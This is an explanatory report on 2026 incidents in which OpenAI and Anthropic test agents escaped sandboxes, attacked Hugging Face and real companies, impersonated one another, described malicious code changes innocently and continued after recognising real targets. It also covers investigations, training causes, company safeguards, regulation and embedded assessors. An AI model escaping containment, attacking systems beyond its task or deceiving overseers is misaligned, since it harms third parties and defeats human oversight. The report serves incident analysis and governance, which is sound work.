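OpenAI's records allowed a detailed reconstruction, but only once the investigators had most of them. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These contained only around 30% of the agents' relevant activity. A later set, selected by a simple search for use of the message board, raised the share to just over 90%. The investigators discovered the successful falsifications only after receiving this later set.

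They tested this larger collection by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six more to a likely author. But the transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the history of missed warnings depends on OpenAI's own account.

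The agents' written reasoning was unusually informative. They wrote openly about cheating and about leaving their assigned task, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look good, even though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. They seem to have assumed that the grader would not read their reasoning, so monitoring might reveal less about later agents that know their reasoning is being read.

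Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, at an estimated cost of $400,000. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given an innocent description of a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand and did not catch Sol lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had.

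The agents themselves had trouble with provenance. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on the message board, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. One agent then appeared to act on a signed message without checking the signature.

Anthropic was able to reconstruct the January break-in from its records seven months later, but in July it did not have a complete list of the records to search. The invoice company could easily make the same mistake if it searched the agent's main log for a fraudster's account number and forgot the test system, or a helper agent that keeps its own log. The company should be able to list every place its agents run before it reports that a search found nothing.

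### Were the models at fault?

On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On 31 August, it gave more weight to the models' role, attributing the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment kept both problems, calling them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

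The main fault was arguably in the configuration. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the task was to attack whatever it found. In one test, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, so The Next Web sees a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks in an environment without the monitoring that the company used elsewhere. Both companies believe that the safeguards in their released products would have blocked or flagged much of the behaviour.

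The argument that the models were at fault rests on what they did once they had evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real system in all four of its runs, but this never made it stop. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but attacked it anyway. Misconfiguration also can't explain the incident that AISI reported in August, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for that test. Anthropic's internal research model did stop, so continuing was not inevitable. Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better, but cautions that three incidents can't establish a trend.

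Both companies suspect that training contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that rewarded cheating or could have, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model did not go as far before this training, nor did the released models that Anthropic tested. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that this is what happened in July. Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the only cause.

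The two explanations are compatible. Claude could not have harmed anyone from a properly sealed sandbox, and it would have done less harm if it had stopped as soon as it recognised a real system. But the configuration explains more of Anthropic's incidents than of OpenAI's, because Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through working barriers by finding flaws in them. OpenAI itself calls its agents' behaviour misaligned, but says it took a rare combination of circumstances to produce it.

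### What the companies changed

Most of the changes strengthen one of the four tools, and the rest strengthen the isolation on which all four depend.

| What the change strengthens | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracking | Collects more security logs across its research systems | Reviews the transcripts of most internal use of its frontier agents |
| Human oversight | Monitors models' reasoning during tests and pages staff, who can stop a run | Uses a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person |
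| Evaluation | Extends alignment tests to models that it uses only internally | Asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution and to state its limits |
| Red-teaming | Is automating regular attacks on its own isolation | Asks partners to have a model try to escape the sandbox before testing begins |
| Isolation and access limits | Restricts or removes internet access from research systems | Moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and now runs cybersecurity tests without internet access by default |

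In June, OpenAI's staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the company's new rule for severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something, so a pause should come within about an hour of the flag. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several of its clusters. An hour's delay would have left plenty of time to limit the damage, provided that the monitor raised the alert. Anthropic's classifier carries less risk because it blocks the action before asking anyone.

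Among other changes, Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". This takes almost no effort. If the model finds that a stated fact is wrong, it may conclude that the whole situation is imaginary, whereas an instruction still applies. The invoice company should likewise tell its agent not to edit the supplier register, whether or not the agent's permissions allow it.

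Both companies also paused some of their training. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August, and Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. The companies gave up training time, which suggests that they took the incidents seriously. But neither has published a test in which outsiders were free to look for new ways around its new safeguards.

### How far the lessons apply to ordinary agents

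Anthropic's first search found problems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't carry over to a company's customer-service or payments agent, because the tests told models to attack computer systems with the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI's incident also depended on unusual conditions, with a model that no customer can use and thousands of agents running side by side for days. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly concluded that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, although they show the risk is no longer hypothetical.

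Ordinary deployments could also be riskier in some respects. The invoice agent has real credentials and a live mailbox from its first day, and its owner has no research team to read millions of transcripts. Nobody knows how often agents cause similar trouble at companies that have never looked for it. Even the developers found most of their cases only when they searched after another company's announcement or after noticing a gap in their own records.

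The invoice company can at least test its own agent for the behaviour that started the trouble at OpenAI. It could give the agent 50 invoices that match no order, so that there is no legitimate way to finish the task, on a system that can't send money or email. The agent should stop and report the problem, but it might instead invent an order number or ask another agent to edit the supplier register. Even if it stopped correctly all 50 times, its failure rate on such invoices could still be as high as 5.8%, so the payment software should continue to refuse any invoice without a matching order.

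## Legal duties, voluntary frameworks and outside assessors

Probably no law requires the invoice company to test its agent on invoices that match no order. Most rules written for AI agents are voluntary. The EU AI Act is binding, but its most detailed duties on logs, oversight and testing cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that pay suppliers. If the company used a similar agent to shortlist accountants for a job, those duties would apply.

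### What the main instruments require

The EU Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, and stricter duties on developers of the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties, which apply whether or not they sign it.

| Instrument | Binding? | Provenance tracking | Human oversight | Evaluation | Red-teaming |
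|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties begin | Automatic logs over the system's lifetime (Article 12) | People can stop the system and override its output (Article 14) | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15), monitoring after release (Article 72) | Resilience to attack, but no explicit duty to use a red team (Article 15) |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes, but the code is voluntary | Technical documentation | No rule on approving single actions | Model evaluation, and continuous risk assessment under the code | Adversarial testing |
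| US NIST framework and agent standards work | No | Work on agent identity and authorisation | Documented oversight processes | Minimum performance and a go/no-go decision | Hijacking tests that adapt to new systems |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework, version 1.5 | No | An identity for each agent, and logs | Approval at significant points, with audits of the oversight | Tests of task execution, tool use and compliance with policy | Controls on new points of attack, such as tools |
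| China's agent measures | Mostly guidance, with standards in preparation | Operating logs and a proposed register of agents | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Safety classes based on use, capability and scale | A project to test open-source agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but organisations can obtain certification | Event logs and data provenance | Assigned roles and responsibilities | Verification, validation and monitoring | No specific requirement |

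Bengio and colleagues compared many of these instruments in a companion report on AI agents, published with the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They write that a Chinese safety framework "mandates" operating logs, but the framework is guidance issued by a standards committee. They also acknowledge that least privilege, one of the principles governments agree on most clearly, is not yet an enforceable regulation.

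Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for example with a stop button, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Singapore's framework, from IMDA, also recommends regular audits to check that human oversight still works. It recommends asking for human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and at limits that the user has set.

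IMDA revised its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, how far it decides how to do them. If the invoice agent can only read emails and create drafts, letting it choose its own steps is fairly safe. If it can release money, the company still has to worry about its permissions, even if it gives the agent detailed written procedures. IMDA also gives responsibilities to the people who use agents. It says organisations should tell them what the agent can do and which data it can reach, and train them so that they can still do the work themselves.

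The American work on agents is less complete. In its general framework for AI risk, NIST asks for minimum performance and a formal decision before release. In 2026 NIST and CAISI also launched an initiative on standards for agents, including ways to identify agents and establish what they are allowed to do. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. This register would help the invoice company find out who runs a supplier's agent, but it would not show how the agent behaves under attack.

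ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate covers the organisation's management system, so it doesn't show how often any particular agent fails.

### When the EU duties begin

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

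The dates for high-risk systems are less settled. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Much of the published guidance is older than this proposal, so companies planning for compliance should take their dates from the current text of the law.

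The duties on models may affect the invoice company only indirectly. The developer of the model it uses has to document and test that model, but can't test the company's permissions, supplier register or approval screen. Nobody will assess those unless the company arranges it.

### The ten principles in the Singapore Consensus

Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing agents. They don't grade each principle, so the last column below is based on their comments about the principle and about the stage of an agent's life it belongs to.

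| Principle | Meaning | Closest tool | State of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its current task needs | Supports all four | Mature |
| Traceable identity | Others can establish which agent acted, and for whom | Provenance tracking | Mature, except for short-lived agents |
| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did | Provenance tracking | Fairly mature |
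| Validated deployment | Release depends on tests suited to the agent's autonomy and use | Evaluation | Developing |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks and recovers from them | Red-teaming | Developing, with open problems in supply chains |
| Multi-agent stability | Agents don't set off failures in one another | Evaluation and red-teaming | Immature |
| Runtime assurance | The agent in use still has the properties that testers validated | Evaluation | Developing |
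| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent | Human oversight | Mature for stopping, less so for reversing |
| Legibility | People can understand the agent's decisions | Human oversight | Established in rules, difficult in practice |
| Human oversight | People decide at points chosen according to risk | Human oversight | Established in rules, strained in practice |

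The mature practices mostly come from ordinary computer security, where engineers already had methods to adapt. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses a published standard to sign its requests to websites, so a website can check that a request came from the agent. No comparable method exists for showing that agents from 50 companies will behave well together. Commercial secrecy adds to the problem, because companies hesitate to let others test their agents.

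Each principle also divides the work among several organisations. To make an agent interruptible, its developer builds a stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, and the deployer decides which events should trigger it. Whoever controls the computing environment is responsible for reversing the agent's effects. A company that buys an agent could easily assume that its supplier has done all three.

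Bengio and colleagues find that governments and developers have independently arrived at similar controls. This agreement makes common standards easier to write, but it is weak evidence that the controls work. Much of the material on practice comes from developers' own descriptions of their products. The companion report leaves several subjects to future work, including how to retire an agent, how to assess agents that change themselves through experience, and how insurers could price an agent's failures.

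### What compliance proves

Suppose the invoice company wants to show that it follows all the relevant guidance. It produces 12 months of logs, a document appointing the finance manager as reviewer, and a report showing that the agent processed 300 test invoices without a mistake. All of these documents are genuine, but the harness may have left tool calls out of the logs, the manager may find only three of 20 planted errors, and the agent could still fail on almost 1% of invoices like those in the test.

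A rule could instead require a result, for example that reviewers find at least 15 of 20 planted errors. Such a rule would test oversight better but is hard to write into law. A target that is reasonable for an agent that makes payments might be absurd for one that books meeting rooms, and a company that planted its own errors could choose obvious ones. Legislators therefore tend to require things that an inspector can verify, such as the existence of a log.

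Such duties make later checking possible, since nobody can create a reliable log after an incident. This is a good reply to the complaint that the duties are empty. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industry, where formal systems collect data on accidents and near misses. Investigators use the data to explain single cases and to find patterns across many.

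*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the possible causes of agent incidents into three groups. Some are in the system, such as dangerous material in a model's training data, some are in its surroundings, such as a prompt injection, and some are in how the agent handles the task, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep this information and supply it on request.

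After a $40,000 fraud, the invoice company's logs might show that the agent read a hidden instruction, which would suggest that the cause was in the agent's environment. If the logs contained only an ordinary request that the agent had misread, the more likely cause would be how the agent handled the task.

Logs can support an investigation only if they are complete and somebody has both the right and a reason to examine them. Complying with a logging rule is therefore useful evidence that an investigation could succeed, but a claim that the agent is safe needs separate evidence.

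Companies can also report problems voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Outsiders can study these cases, but the reports can't show how many similar cases OpenAI left out or never found.

### What makes an assessor independent

An outside assessor can close part of this gap, depending on how independent it is. Its independence depends partly on who chooses what to examine, who sees the raw records, who pays, and who controls publication. An assessor may be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, if the invoice company asked an unpaid professor to review 300 invoices but picked them itself, the professor's financial independence would be of little help.

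Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets criteria for evaluators, which include expertise in testing advanced models. An evaluator should also hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. In practice, evaluators still depend on the company for access, which it can usually withdraw.

Assessors need access to more than the finished model because some problems arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much also depends on things outside the model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

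Before the incident, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR, an outside assessor, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included the models' raw written reasoning. The newer arrangements place assessors inside the company for longer.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look Under the Hood*, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

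OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

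| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Its findings, with redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, subject to redaction |
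| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Results on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the inside of models | Models' internal activity | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

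The agreements fix the broad subjects but leave some choices open. Within its training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how any refusal affected its conclusions, so readers can at least see where the assessment was weak.

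Transluce looks independent in terms of payment because it takes no money from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

Goodfire is harder to classify as an outside assessor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks its role resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its work will mainly help OpenAI improve its models.

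### Who controls publication

METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for broader redactions, covering any confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to disclose the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

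Apollo faces an extra restriction on publishing what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation. If an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but gives the company considerable influence over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

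The restriction on internal models may be the most serious one. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on such a model, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public how that model behaved in its tests. The full findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but outsiders would have to trust the committee.

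### Are the limits too strict?

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not keep Altman's promise.

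Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. If its terms are no wider than the current ones, the claim that the current assessment is only a first step will be much less convincing.

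The companies have better reasons for some limits than for others. Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power. Assessors can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could exploit.

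These reasons justify removing the details of an attack or delaying a report for a few weeks. They don't obviously justify withholding every result about internal models, because an assessor could report that a model tried to evade monitoring without explaining how to build or attack the model.

METR's wider access at Anthropic has also drawn criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client could not audit that client.

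METR's record is some evidence that it is independent of the companies it assesses. In two three-week exercises, its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. In November it published a review of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the review raised concern and prompted calls for regulation. An assessor that was merely protecting the company would probably have published less. METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which makes hiring easier.

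The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors when it dislikes their report. Ending METR's access would probably damage Anthropic's reputation, and METR could explain publicly what had happened. That discourages interference only as long as Anthropic cares more about its reputation than about what METR is about to publish.

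### Investigating the worst incidents

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much the terms of an outside assessment matter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI did not pay for the assessment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, but it could redact non-public information. METR (2026) stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction covered a server's name or the main finding.

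The investigation's limited scope was a larger problem than the redactions. It excluded OpenAI's own response, earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did but could not independently establish how training had contributed or whether the repairs were adequate. Some critics praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it.

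METR had already proposed something more thorough in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions. The first covers the behaviour: which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it.

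To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without part of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one sooner so that the public gets the basic facts.

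The case for a standing process rests on many incidents. METR's report on the four companies documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. Investigating all 44 in depth would be impractical, so METR would have companies log every case and reserve full investigations for the most serious. Someone outside the company should help decide which cases those are.

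### California's lawsuit and the European Commission's inquiries

Courts and regulators can demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These were still allegations in early December, when the case was less than three weeks old.

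Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on OpenAI's records of the early warnings its staff received, which could help either side. California could argue that agents that had already escaped their limits were likely to do so again. OpenAI could answer that the agents combined weaknesses nobody had known about.

The European Commission has moved more slowly. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

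The Commission may first have to establish that the law applies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they had planned simulations and that the agents reached real systems by accident. The Commission could reply that the effects on Hugging Face and other organisations were real whatever the companies had planned. The exemption would also apply less clearly if a model was already on sale at the time of the test.

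If the lawyers' argument succeeds, any developer could run its most capable model internally for months, with thousands of agents and real computing resources, before most of the Act's duties on that model began.
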